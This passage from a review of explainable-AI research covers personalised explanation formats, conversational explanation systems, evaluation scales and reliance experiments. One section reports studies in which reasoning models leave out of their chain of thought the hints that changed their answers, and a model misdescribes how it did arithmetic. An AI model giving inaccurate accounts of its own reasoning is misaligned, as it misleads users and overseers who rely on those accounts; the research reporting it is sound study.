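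In both versions, the penalty depends on the number of mistakes as well as their rate, which matters when some formats appear more often than others. In the version in the text, 2 wrong turns in 10 give language a value of 2.5 before the division by n, while 1 wrong turn in 2 gives the heat map a value of 2. The program would then favour the heat map, although that format misled the participant half the time. This is useful for trying out formats that have had few chances, but it also exposes people to explanations with a poor record. If every turn with some format has been wrong, the formula divides by zero, so a working program needs a separate rule for that case.

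### Whether balancing helped

Before testing the program, Silva and colleagues had 30 people use each format for three journeys. People clearly preferred language, followed by heat maps and then decision trees. They also accepted fewer wrong suggestions with language than with heat maps. The trees took longest to read, but people using them were less likely to make two mistakes in a row.

Liking a format did not predict doing well with it. The researchers grouped people by favourite format and found no significant differences in how the groups performed, and people who favoured heat maps did not do best with them. With 30 participants, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but the result is still a reason not to let users' choices alone determine which explanation they get, at least where a mistake matters.

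A second study tested the balancing program on 60 people. Each person made three journeys with it and three with one of four alternatives. The comparisons with random choice, preference alone and language for everyone had 12 participants each, and the comparison with performance alone had 24.

| Alternative | Result for the balancing program |
|---|---|
| Random choice of format | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions and felt it suited their preferences better |
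| Preference alone | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions and took fewer unnecessary steps, but gave fewer "yes" answers |
| Performance alone | No significant difference |
| Language for everyone | No significant difference |

Balancing therefore beat following people's preferences. The "yes" answers show that participants enjoyed the preferred formats more at the time, but they did not rate that version significantly higher afterwards. Silva and colleagues conclude that people cared more about reaching the goal than about getting their favourite format. Balancing also did not differ from adapting to performance alone, which fits this conclusion and leaves little evidence that adding preferences to the program was worthwhile.

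The evidence is weak even for the positive results. The researchers report 20 tests across the four comparisons, and five were significant, with p-values between 0.018 and 0.038. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, and none of the five would remain significant after a strict correction for 20 tests.

The comparison with language matters most to a designer, because giving everyone a sentence is much easier than running a neural network at every junction. Silva and colleagues argue that balancing will do no worse than the best single format, so designers could use it in a new setting without first finding out which format is best. Twelve people are too few to establish that. The researchers had also trained the program's network partly on data from the first 30 participants, so it relied on the kind of study it is supposed to replace. On this evidence, a designer who can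 test three formats on 30 people should do so, then give everyone the best one and let anyone who can't use it switch.

The program also needs the right answer to count mistakes. In the simulation it always had the best route, even when the assistant suggested the wrong one. A real assistant with that information would give the correct direction. In other settings the answer may arrive late or never. A clinic may wait years to learn whether a patient has a heart attack, and even then one outcome doesn't show whether the doctor was right to act on the flag.

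Using feedback creates a privacy risk. A program like this has to record each person's errors, and an employer could use that record to judge staff. Storing only the counts for each format would reduce the risk, because the formula doesn't use where or when each error happened.

### Learning the order of sentences

The best evidence that individuals need different explanations comes from Munduku, which personalised only the order of the six sentences in each explanation and kept the content and wording the same. The system learned the order from what people had written earlier, without asking them what they preferred.

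First, 122 people wrote freely about four situations, such as choosing a mobile phone plan or a cleaning service. Each situation came with six pieces of information, including the price, the availability and the conditions of use. A program estimated how prominently each piece featured in each person's texts and averaged the results over the four texts. It then ordered the six sentences of a new explanation from most to least prominent, placing two together if the person had tended to mention them in the same sentence. Someone whose texts matched the price information most closely would read about price first, regardless of where the price had come up in the texts.

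The new explanations recommended a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each participant read four explanations, each in a different kind of order, with no time limit. After each text disappeared, the participant answered two questions about it, one on a single fact and one that required combining several facts.

| Source of the order | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The reader's own earlier texts | 86.5% |
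| Another participant's texts | 66.0% |
| The average of all other participants | 63.9% |
| A language model with the reader's profile and the new situation | 73.0% |

The tutoring and driving studies lack the comparison with another participant's order. The same rule produced both orders, so the method's advantage can't come merely from writing better explanations for everyone. An order that suited one person worked less well for another, as we would expect if personalisation helps. Participants were not reliably more willing to accept the recommendations, so the method seems to have improved comprehension without making the explanations more persuasive.

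A gap of 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for rearranging six short sentences that people could read as slowly as they liked. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. The questions also tested memory because the text had disappeared, so a patient who can keep her explanation in front of her may gain less. Munduku did not include an order that a good editor had chosen for everyone. The average order cannot stand in for one, because it did slightly worse than a stranger's order.

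Users also have to write four texts before they receive their first personalised explanation. That would be too much work for someone who wants to know why a bank refused one loan. It is more plausible for a doctor who writes notes every day and reads the same system's explanations for years, provided she has agreed to let the system analyse her notes. The system could then keep the few numbers it needs for the order and delete its copy of the notes.

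## Explaining through conversation and language models

A system that learns from a reader's earlier choices needs time to do so, and it can still predict her needs incorrectly. Letting her ask questions requires no record of her earlier choices, so it can help someone who deals with the system only once.

### Questions that change the explanation

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, argue that personalising an explanation should mean changing its content, and that users can do this themselves. Many interactive tools only let people adjust a chart or switch between methods. Sokol and Flach's system, Glass-Box, is a voice assistant with a text chat. It explains credit decisions made by a decision tree trained on German credit data. Visitors at two events scanned a card to choose one of ten fictional applicants, changed any details they liked ("I am 27 years old,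 not 45") and asked about the decision.

When a user asks "Why?", Glass-Box gives the shortest counterfactual it can find. The user can then exclude a feature from the counterfactual, require one, or propose a different change. The table applies these questions to the clinic's patient. She has 3 points for smoking, 2 for blood pressure and 1 for cholesterol, and is flagged if her total is 5 or more.

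| Question | What the system looks for | Answer for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The shortest counterfactual | No flag if you didn't smoke |
| Why, despite my smoking? | A counterfactual that leaves smoking alone | No flag if your blood pressure were normal |
| Why, given my cholesterol? | A counterfactual that includes cholesterol | No flag if your cholesterol and blood pressure were both normal |
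| What if my cholesterol were normal? | The result of the user's own change | The flag would stay, at 5 points |

A patient who doesn't intend to quit smoking gets a useful answer from the second question, and the clinic doesn't need to know anything about her beforehand. The third answer is true but misleading, because normal blood pressure alone would be enough. A patient who already blames her cholesterol could take that answer as confirmation that she is right. The answer to the last question would correct her, but only if she thought to ask it.

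Users could also ask whether a decision was fair. Glass-Box then searched for a counterfactual that changed a protected attribute, such as age or gender, and reported unfair treatment if it found one. Finding none is weaker evidence that the decision was fair, because a model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity can still disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes, which this search would miss.

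Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback from 17 people, six at an AI conference and eleven at a public research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and reported that the personalised explanations, unlike the default one, contained what they wanted to know. Some disliked the slow, unnatural speech. Participants most often worried that they couldn't argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. An applicant using her right to contest a loan refusal would have the same difficulty, since a program that answers questions about a decision may be unable to change it.

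Precise answers also reveal how the model works. "Had you been older than 25" discloses a threshold in the decision tree, and someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct the tree, then copy it or game it. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions or replacing exact figures with phrases such as "slightly older". Such phrases are less useful to honest users, because an applicant who is told they need a "slightly higher" income doesn't know to aim for €4,400 a month.

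### From a question to a calculation

Glass-Box recognised only a few forms of question. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses a language model to translate more freely worded questions into short queries. A separate program runs each query on the model that the user wants to understand, so the language model doesn't need information about why that model made a prediction.

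In their example, a user asks questions about a model that predicts diabetes. The table traces one of these questions. The query shown is reconstructed from the system's published list of operations.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Question | What would happen to the predictions for patients over 30 if their BMI rose by 10? |
| Query | predict(change(filter(patients, age, 30, greater than), bmi, 10, increase)) |
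| Calculation | The program selects the patients over 30, adds 10 to each BMI and runs the diabetes model on the altered records |
| Result | The model predicts diabetes for 69.9% of them, up from 53.2% with their real BMI |
| Answer | A short text that repeats the conditions and gives the percentages |

The user can then ask how important BMI is "on the over thirty group", and the system reuses the earlier selection of patients. BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among the eight features, behind glucose and a score for family history. When the user asks about the model's mistakes, the system lists rules. One covers 53 patients, and the model is wrong about 62.3% of them. Another covers two patients, and the model is wrong about both. The system presents the two rules in the same format, although two patients are too few to establish a pattern.

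These answers are faithful to the diabetes model as long as the query is right, but they don't show what would happen to patients who gained that much weight, because the calculation leaves their glucose unchanged.

The translation is the least reliable step. To test it, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions about each of three datasets, paid crowd workers to reword them, and checked whether the system produced exactly the right query. The best version translated 63.5% of questions about loans correctly, 66.4% about reoffending and 76.8% about diabetes. When a question needed a combination of operations that was missing from the training data, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%. Today's language models are much stronger and should translate far better.

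TalkToModel allows only queries that fit its grammar, so when it misunderstands a question, the query still runs and returns a correct answer to a different question. Repeating the query's conditions in the answer is a simple safeguard. A user who asked about patients over 30 can see the mistake if the answer says "age greater than 50".

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a conventional dashboard on questions such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. They report that people were more effective with TalkToModel. Of the healthcare workers, 84.4% felt they reached answers faster, and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it in future, compared with only 53.8% of the machine learning graduate students. But the researchers supplied the questions, so participants didn't have to work out what to ask, as real users do. A patient who doesn't suspect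 that her blood pressure matters has no reason to ask about it, so a clinic that offers a chat should still give her a short explanation first.

A prepared list of suggested questions could help too, particularly with a new system. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes a chat interface to a cardiovascular risk model in which clinicians can ask what variables the model uses and whose records it was trained on. After calculating a patient's risk, they can ask why it is high, and the interface runs explainability tools to answer.

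### What the language model has to work from

Language models can also write the explanation itself. How far a reader can rely on it depends on the input the language model received, which may not be clear from the text.

| Task | What the language model has | A possible error at the clinic | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a computed explanation | The points for each risk factor | Calling cholesterol a main reason for the flag | Compare the text with the points |
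| Guessing at another model's reasons | The patient's record and the flag | Blaming her weight, which the score doesn't use | Examine the score itself |
| Explaining its own answer | The conversation so far | Naming her blood pressure when a doctor's passing remark tipped the answer | Change the input and see whether the answer changes |

All three can produce the same fluent paragraph. A description is the easiest to keep faithful, because every statement in it should correspond to something in the computed explanation, and a person or a program can check for any that don't. But a description also repeats any fault in that explanation, so if LIME has approximated the model badly, even a perfect description of the LIME chart will be wrong about the model.

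### Describing a chart in words

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether people find such descriptions helpful. They gave the language model GPT-5.6 Sol images of charts and heat maps, along with facts about the models behind them. For each image, it wrote a text explaining how to read the image, what it showed in this case and what that meant in practice. In August 2026, 128 people recruited online each saw seven examples, both with and without the text. The examples included a LIME chart for a heart-attack prediction and a heat map of a faulty circuit board.

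The text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01, both on five-point scales. Perceived understanding rose in all seven examples. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model had similar results.

Both measures are self-ratings. Participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement that they trusted its prediction. The researchers did not test whether participants understood the model or whether their trust was warranted. The rise in perceived understanding accounted statistically for nearly all of the rise in trust, but Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this would also happen if the text created an illusion of understanding. In the comment-filter experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their test scores.

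The texts also included more than a description, because the researchers had asked for any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about the circuit board ended by reporting that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study, which the version without text did not mention. The circuit board was one of the two examples with the largest gains on both ratings, so part of the effect may have come from the reported accuracy gain. A fairer comparison would have given everyone the accuracy figures.

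People who seldom used explanation tools benefited most, perhaps because they found the pictures hardest to understand, but they were also the least able to notice mistakes in the text. The measure of familiarity is doubtful because 59.4% of participants reported using such tools at least weekly, which seems high for an online panel.

The circuit-board text does show how a careful description can add to a picture. It explains that yellow marks the area that most influenced the model, and that the heat map shows where the model found an anomaly but not what kind of defect it is. Many people would not think of that limit just from seeing a bright patch on a circuit board.

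### Writing for a particular reader

Language models make it easy to write a separate explanation for each audience, but they may not produce the version requested. In *Mind the Prompt*, readers saw explanations of work plans for teams of robots and people and chose the intended audience from three options. They were right 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for agriculture, while guessing would have been right about a third of the time. Only five people took part, all academics with a background in computer science.

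The low scores are partly due to the study's design. The researchers combined each audience with every tone, level of detail and format, so some explanations for non-experts were formal and highly detailed, and readers could reasonably think they were meant for experts. Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, with 23.3% matched correctly in the agricultural case, compared with 90% of those for AI experts.

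In a separate study with 32 people, the language model wrote 19 of them an explanation of the construction plan "in high detail", and 12 of the 19 called it a summary. Participants then chose the detail, tone and format they preferred and received a new version. Of their 96 ratings of these features, 40 went up, 30 went down and 26 stayed the same. Many people were therefore less satisfied with the version they had asked for. An instruction such as "in high detail" has no fixed meaning, so a designer would do better to specify the content, for example by requiring the points, the threshold and both changes that would lift the flag.

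### Medical reasons that are not the model's reasons

A language model given only a patient's record and a prediction can usually produce a medical argument for the prediction. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of trusted documents and gives the language model the relevant passages. This makes the facts in the argument more likely to be true, but they may still have had no part in producing the prediction.

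*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that illustrates the difference. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicts whether a patient has diabetes, and LIME estimates which features mattered. The system can use a language model to put the LIME scores into plain words with medical context, or to answer a doctor's questions about them. In the tested version, however, the language model received the patient's data along with retrieved medical texts, made its own prediction, and gave reasons for that prediction. The system showed those reasons only when the two predictions agreed, so a doctor would see the forest's prediction with another model's reasons.

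The published example concerns a patient with a glucose level of 187. The language model compared this with a normal range of 70 to 99 and a prediabetes range of 110 to 125, and concluded that the patient had diabetes, although it had just noted that the retrieved documents "do not give specific criteria for diagnosing diabetes". Those ranges apply to fasting blood, but the glucose values in this dataset come from a test two hours after a sugary drink, for which the usual threshold for diabetes is 200. The patient did have diabetes, and LIME also ranked glucose first, so neither the agreement between the models nor a comparison with LIME would have exposed the faulty reasoning.

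Agreement is also weak evidence that a prediction is right. The forest was correct for 75% of test patients and the language model for 71%, and they agreed on 82%. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so both were right for about 64% of patients and both wrong for about 18%. Among the patients for whom the system would show an explanation, the prediction was wrong about 22% of the time (18 out of 82), hardly better than the forest's overall error rate of 25%. Mannocci and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they did not test whether the explanations helped clinicians.

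Some researchers think that users often need medical reasons more than an account of the algorithm. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose "Explanatory AI", which answers "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" Where appropriate, they would prioritize plausibility in context over full algorithmic detail. Their proposal draws on interviews with AI experts and nursing staff in German home care. For instance, a nurse who has to change a patient's dose needs to know why the change makes clinical sense, which a list of SHAP values for age and kidney function won't explain.

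They are right that these are different questions, and a nurse may need answers to both. But an explanation can mislead by answering one while appearing to answer the other. A language model can often find a plausible medical case even for a wrong recommendation, and a nurse who takes it for the system's reasoning loses a chance to notice the error. Meske and colleagues ask how designers can keep such explanations faithful. A modest solution is to put the factors the system used under one heading and the medical background, with its sources, under another.

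### A language model's reasons for its own answer

When a language model makes the recommendation itself, there may be no computed explanation to describe. A user can ask the model for its reasons or read its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. But either may omit what determined the answer or include steps that did not affect it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates may differ for newer models, but the experiment shows that a coherent chain of thought can leave out what changed the answer.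 Driving models that state reasons for their manoeuvres may also leave out what determined them.

Researchers can sometimes look inside the model instead. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) discusses work in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The traces showed an intermediate step for Texas before the answer, Austin, so "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would have been a faithful explanation. Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but the traces showed parallel routes, one estimating the size of the sum and another working out its last digit.

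The same model can explain one answer correctly and another incorrectly, and the reader can't tell which is which from its tone. Tracing isn't yet a practical remedy for users. According to Pafla and colleagues, it gives interpretable results for only about 35% of prompts, and researchers have to group and name many of the internal features by hand. Pafla and colleagues warn that people may mistake these names, which are human interpretations, for the model's own concepts.

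### Whether fluent text takes away the means of checking

Pafla and colleagues object more broadly to explanation by chat. They argue that people understand a system through what they can do with it, such as changing one fact, predicting the effect and correcting a mistake. A system is explainable to its users if it gives them reliable ways to do these things, and fluent text doesn't provide them.

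They illustrate the argument with an invented urgent-care clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. Its first tool is a score. An abnormal heart tracing adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) adds 1, age over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points get a same-day appointment. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points. When the laboratory reports raised troponin, the nurse updates that field and the score rises to 2.5. All the staff could have predicted this change, and anyone can dispute it.

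The clinic then adds a chatbot, which recommends a same-day appointment and gives sensible-sounding reasons. A physician asks what would happen if only the troponin result were normal. The chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture, but that it would probably still recommend the appointment. When the nurse updates the result, both the recommendation and the reasons change, but the staff can't trace the change to a rule. More explanation of the same kind wouldn't help, because the physician wants to know exactly how one fact affects the decision.

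The best reply is that the problem is the chatbot's lack of a connection to a calculation, not language itself. If it ran the score and reported the result, as TalkToModel does with its queries, it could answer the question about troponin exactly: the total would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 and the patient would no longer qualify. Pafla and colleagues accept much of this. They limit their claim to open-ended chat without such a connection, and suggest that records of the tools a system used, or intermediate results that people can edit, might provide one. They also warn that a language model placed on top of an explainable model can obscure it. For example, a chatbot might call 1.5 points "borderline" and leave out the threshold. The clinic should therefore keep the score on the screen beside the chat.

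When a language model makes the decision itself, the staff can still change the troponin result in the record and run the model again, several times if the answers vary. This tests the system's actual behavior rather than its description of what it would do. The staff learn less from this than from the score, because each test covers one patient and does not reveal a rule that they can apply to the next.

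Handles also need to be explained in words. A patient who has never heard of troponin can't use that field, however reliably it changes the total. Another of Pafla and colleagues' examples depends on speech. A waiting-room screen calls numbers out of order, and an automated notice about medical priorities calms no one. A clerk then explains that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that the queue will then return to number 10. People sit down again because they can check her words against the screen. A chatbot could give the clinic's patient an explanation she can check in the same way, by telling her that normal blood pressure would lower her total from 6 points to 4 and letting her change the entry to see.

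## Testing understanding and reliance

When a patient changes her blood pressure entry and sees the clinic's score fall from 6 points to 4, she has checked one statement about the score. The clinic still doesn't know whether she understood the rest of the explanation. The easiest way to find out is to ask her. It takes more effort to have her predict the score in other cases, or to test whether doctors who read the explanations make better decisions. The results of these tests often contradict what people say when asked.

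### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale (SCS) in 2020 as a quick way to rate an explanation or the screen that presents it. Users score each of ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the paper's only example, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease.

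| Statement, in paraphrase | Doctor's mark |
|---|---|
| 1. The data covered the known causes in enough detail | 3 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3. I could get more or less detail when I wanted it | 5 |
| 4. I understood the explanations without help | 5 |
| 5. They helped me understand cause and effect | 5 |
| 6. I could use them with the knowledge I had | 3 |
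| 7. They did not contradict each other | 5 |
| 8. Most people would soon learn to understand them | 3 |
| 9. I didn't need other references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| 10. They arrived promptly and efficiently | 5 |
| Total | 43 |

The score is the total divided by the highest possible total, so here it is 43/50, or 0.86.

The SCS is modelled on the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke created in 1986 and which designers still use for all kinds of products. Some statements are close adaptations, such as statement 8, which comes from a SUS statement that most people would learn to use the system quickly. But half of the SUS statements are complaints, such as that the system was unnecessarily complex, and agreeing with those lowers the score. All ten SCS statements are favourable. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" ten times without reading therefore gives a product 50 out of 100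 on the SUS, but an explanation a perfect 1.0 on the SCS.

SCS scores also look higher than they are because the lowest mark for each item is 1. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2, and a user who is neutral about everything produces 0.6. On a scale starting at 0, the doctor's 0.86 would be (43 − 10)/40, or about 0.83. Researchers know from decades of use that the average SUS score is about 68. Holzinger and colleagues give no average for the SCS, so it is hard to say whether 0.86 is good.

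Adding up the marks treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the answers only have an order. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The total also hides which statements a user rejected. A patient could strongly disagree with two statements, that she understood the explanations and that they helped her understand cause and effect, but strongly agree with the other eight and still produce a score of 0.84. The separate marks are more useful to a designer, who can respond to a low mark for statement 3 by adding a button for more detail.

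In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) translated the scale into Italian and asked 15 experts whether each statement was necessary. They calculated

CVR = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2),

where N is the number of experts and n is the number who called the statement necessary. The result (the content validity ratio) is 1 if all of them do and 0 if half do. Statement 8 scored 0.08, far below the required 0.49, so they removed it. It does ask users to guess about other people. The statement about cause and effect had the next lowest ratio, 0.55, although causal understanding is what the scale is supposed to measure. Attanasio and Mortezapour kept it with new wording. Five students then thought aloud while answering, to show whether the questions were clear. Attanasio and Mortezapour did not test whether people give the same answers on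 another day, and they recommend that others do so. They also did not compare the ratings with a test of what users had understood.

Researchers have used the scale without that evidence. Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, applied it to a web tool that predicts the course of tongue cancer. Three reviewers checked the questionnaire beforehand and agreed that it suited the study, but their agreement is not evidence that pathologists who give high marks understand the tool better.

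### What healthcare researchers measure

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people used explanations from working AI systems. More studies measured understanding than anything else, but 17 of the 33 that did so relied only on what users reported. Just two used questionnaires to test users' mental models, meaning their ideas of how the system worked. About 30 studies measured trust. Most research teams wrote their own questions and almost none reused anyone else's, so their results are hard to compare.

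The review counts only two studies of reliance, but it defines reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine. It puts studies of how often users changed their decisions in another category, and 23 studies compared users' decisions with the correct answers. Healthcare researchers therefore test decisions more often than a reader might infer from the count of two.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one study they describe, experts found the charts easy to read and could pick out the major and minor factors, but did not understand how the model worked. The clinic's patient could read a bar chart of her points correctly without realising that the flag depends on a threshold. Asking her "Was the explanation clear?" would not reveal this.

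### Predicting what the system will do

A simulation test measures how well people understand a system by having them predict its behavior. In a forward test, they see a new case and predict the system's output. In a counterfactual test, they say what change to the case would produce a different output.

To test whether a patient has understood its score, the clinic could ask a forward question, such as whether the score would flag a 65-year-old non-smoker with high blood pressure (2 points) and high cholesterol (1 point). It would, because his age adds 2 points, which brings him to the 5 needed for a flag. The clinic could also ask a counterfactual question, such as whether normal cholesterol would lift his flag. It would, because his total would drop to 4, although the same change would not lift the flag of the 50-year-old smoker with 6 points. A patient who has only memorised that cholesterol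 makes no difference will get the counterfactual question wrong.

That test would be too demanding for a patient who only needs to know how to get her own flag removed. The clinic could ask her only about changes to her own record. A doctor who uses the score every day should be able to answer questions about other patients too.

People's sense of whether they can predict a system is a poor substitute for testing whether they can. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a six-item questionnaire about this feeling and compares the answers with people's actual predictions. The program in the study judged the mood of restaurant reviews by adding up a score for each word, so it made systematic mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. The 200 participants studied 20 labelled reviews, half of them with wrong labels, and then predicted the labels of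 new sentences. Some saw the importance of each word as a heat map, some as a bar chart, and others saw no explanation. The explanations were faithful because the program did work by adding up word scores.

People felt better able to predict the program with heat maps than with bar charts showing the same information, but the format made no significant difference to how well they predicted it. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people's predictions got worse, but they felt just as confident in them. The correlation between how well people felt they could predict the program and their share of correct predictions was only 0.05. A more flexible analysis did link feeling better able to predict the program with moderately better predictions, but it also found that people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately.

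With only 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the format on predictions. Its results also matter for explanations that depend on users' questions, because 21.3% of the participants who could type in their own sentences and see what the program did with them never tried it, even though this is an excellent way to learn how the program behaves.

### Weights against rules

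In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used both kinds of simulation test to compare two global explanations. A neural network sorted wines or mushrooms into two types using six attributes. One group of participants saw weights. They could multiply a wine's attributes by these weights and add up the results, and the sign of the total gave the type. Another group saw rules in a small decision tree, and a third saw a mixture. The 340 participants each predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, then tried to change its answer in 40 more by altering one attribute. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

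| Task | Correct with weights | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wine: predict the answer from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms: predict it with the explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine: change the answer | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Neither explanation was better overall. The mushroom data contained more patterns that a tree can represent but a weighted sum can't, such as one type being common among both very small and very large specimens. But people found the tree's rules hard to remember. Hiding the tree lowered correct predictions from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. A designer would therefore need to know whether readers will have the explanation in front of them when they use it, as a nurse with the rules on her screen would, but a patient who heard them once in an appointment would not.

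The researchers chose cases so that each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time. Anyone who applied the visible tree perfectly would therefore have scored about 90%. Participants scored 11 to 15 points lower.

The counterfactual scores are harder to interpret. Participants succeeded only if the network changed its answer, but the weights and rules only approximated the network. Someone could read in the tree that the type changes at 11% alcohol, raise a wine to 11.1%, and fail because the network's boundary was at 11.5%. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation was unfaithful or that the participant misunderstood it. To tell the two apart, researchers could also count how often participants' changes would have worked if the explanation had been exactly right.

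The results also cover only people who passed a short comprehension check on the screen and the explanations. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed, nearly half of everyone who took the check. This is reasonable for comparing weights with rules, but a bank can't exclude applicants who find its explanation confusing.

### Simulated readers

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built CoXAM, a program that imitates people reading the two explanations. They first had 24 students think aloud during the tasks and identified seven strategies. Some students roughly multiplied and added the weights. Others only remembered, for example, that a wide mushroom was probably Type 1. When asked to change the network's answer, some repeated the change they had made last time.

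CoXAM gives each simulated reader a memory in which facts fade unless the reader uses them often. The reader then picks a strategy by weighing its chance of success against the time it takes:

value = chance of being right − (cost per second × seconds needed)

Suppose one strategy is right 73% of the time and takes 11.1 seconds, and another is right 71% of the time and takes 9.1 seconds. If a strategy's value is its accuracy minus 0.02 for each second it takes, the values are 0.51 and 0.53, so the reader chooses the quicker strategy even though it is less accurate. Similarly, when CoXAM had both explanations of the wine network, it selected following the tree, which took 9.1 seconds, over the slightly more accurate method based on weights, which took 11.1 seconds.

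The simulated readers' average scores were close to the real ones. Across 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility, the typical error was 1.8 percentage points for predicting the network's answer and 5.5 for changing it. However, the researchers had adjusted each simulated reader to match one real participant's answers. The agreement therefore shows that CoXAM can describe people who have already taken the test, but not that it could predict how new people would cope with a new explanation, which a designer would want to know.

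CoXAM also covers only tables with a few attributes and explanations made of weights or rules, and its strategies came from undergraduates. Patients who struggle with numbers might use a strategy that none of the students used. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to find likely problems before a study with real users, and limiting it to that role seems sensible. A designer could use it to drop the worst of ten draft explanations, then test the rest on people.

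### Appropriate reliance

Someone who can predict a system's answer may still not know whether it is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) cites evidence that the explanation that does best in simulation tests, where people predict the system's answer, may not lead to the best decisions. When people use AI for advice, researchers also need to know which advice those people follow.

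*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. In the invented example below, a moderator checks 100 comments that a filter has labelled toxic or non-toxic. The filter has labelled 80 of them correctly. She does this once with only the labels and once, on similar comments, with words highlighted to explain the labels.

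| | Labels alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 70 | 74 |
| Correct labels rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 6 | 14 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 14 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 80 |
| Her trust in the filter, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

With the explanations, she trusts the filter more and accepts 88 of its labels instead of 76. She rejects fewer correct labels but accepts many more wrong ones, so she makes four more mistakes overall and does no better than the filter would have done without her. Researchers who used only a questionnaire about trust would count this as a success.

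The same change in behaviour would help if the filter were more accurate. If it were right about 95 comments in 100, and she accepted correct and wrong labels at the same rates as before, she would make about 87 correct decisions with the labels alone and 89 with explanations. Explanations would improve her decisions only if the filter were right more than about 89% of the time. Researchers should therefore report how people treat correct and wrong advice separately, because the overall accuracy in an experiment depends on how much wrong advice the researchers include.

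People's reports of how much they rely on a system only roughly match their behaviour. In an experiment by Sun, participants' ratings of their reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the system's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. Participants who used the explanations more tended to report relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less.

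### Experiments on overreliance

Bansal and colleagues noticed a flaw in earlier experiments that had found benefits from explanations. The AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Anything that persuaded people to accept more of the AI's advice would have improved their results, and they would have done best by accepting all of it.

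Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews, and short arguments written by a person for the logic questions. Participants found out after each case whether they had been right, and earned more for correct answers.

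On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations also brought no significant gain on the other two tasks, the book reviews and logic questions. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and harmed them when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations of wrong answers did not harm people in this way, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes.

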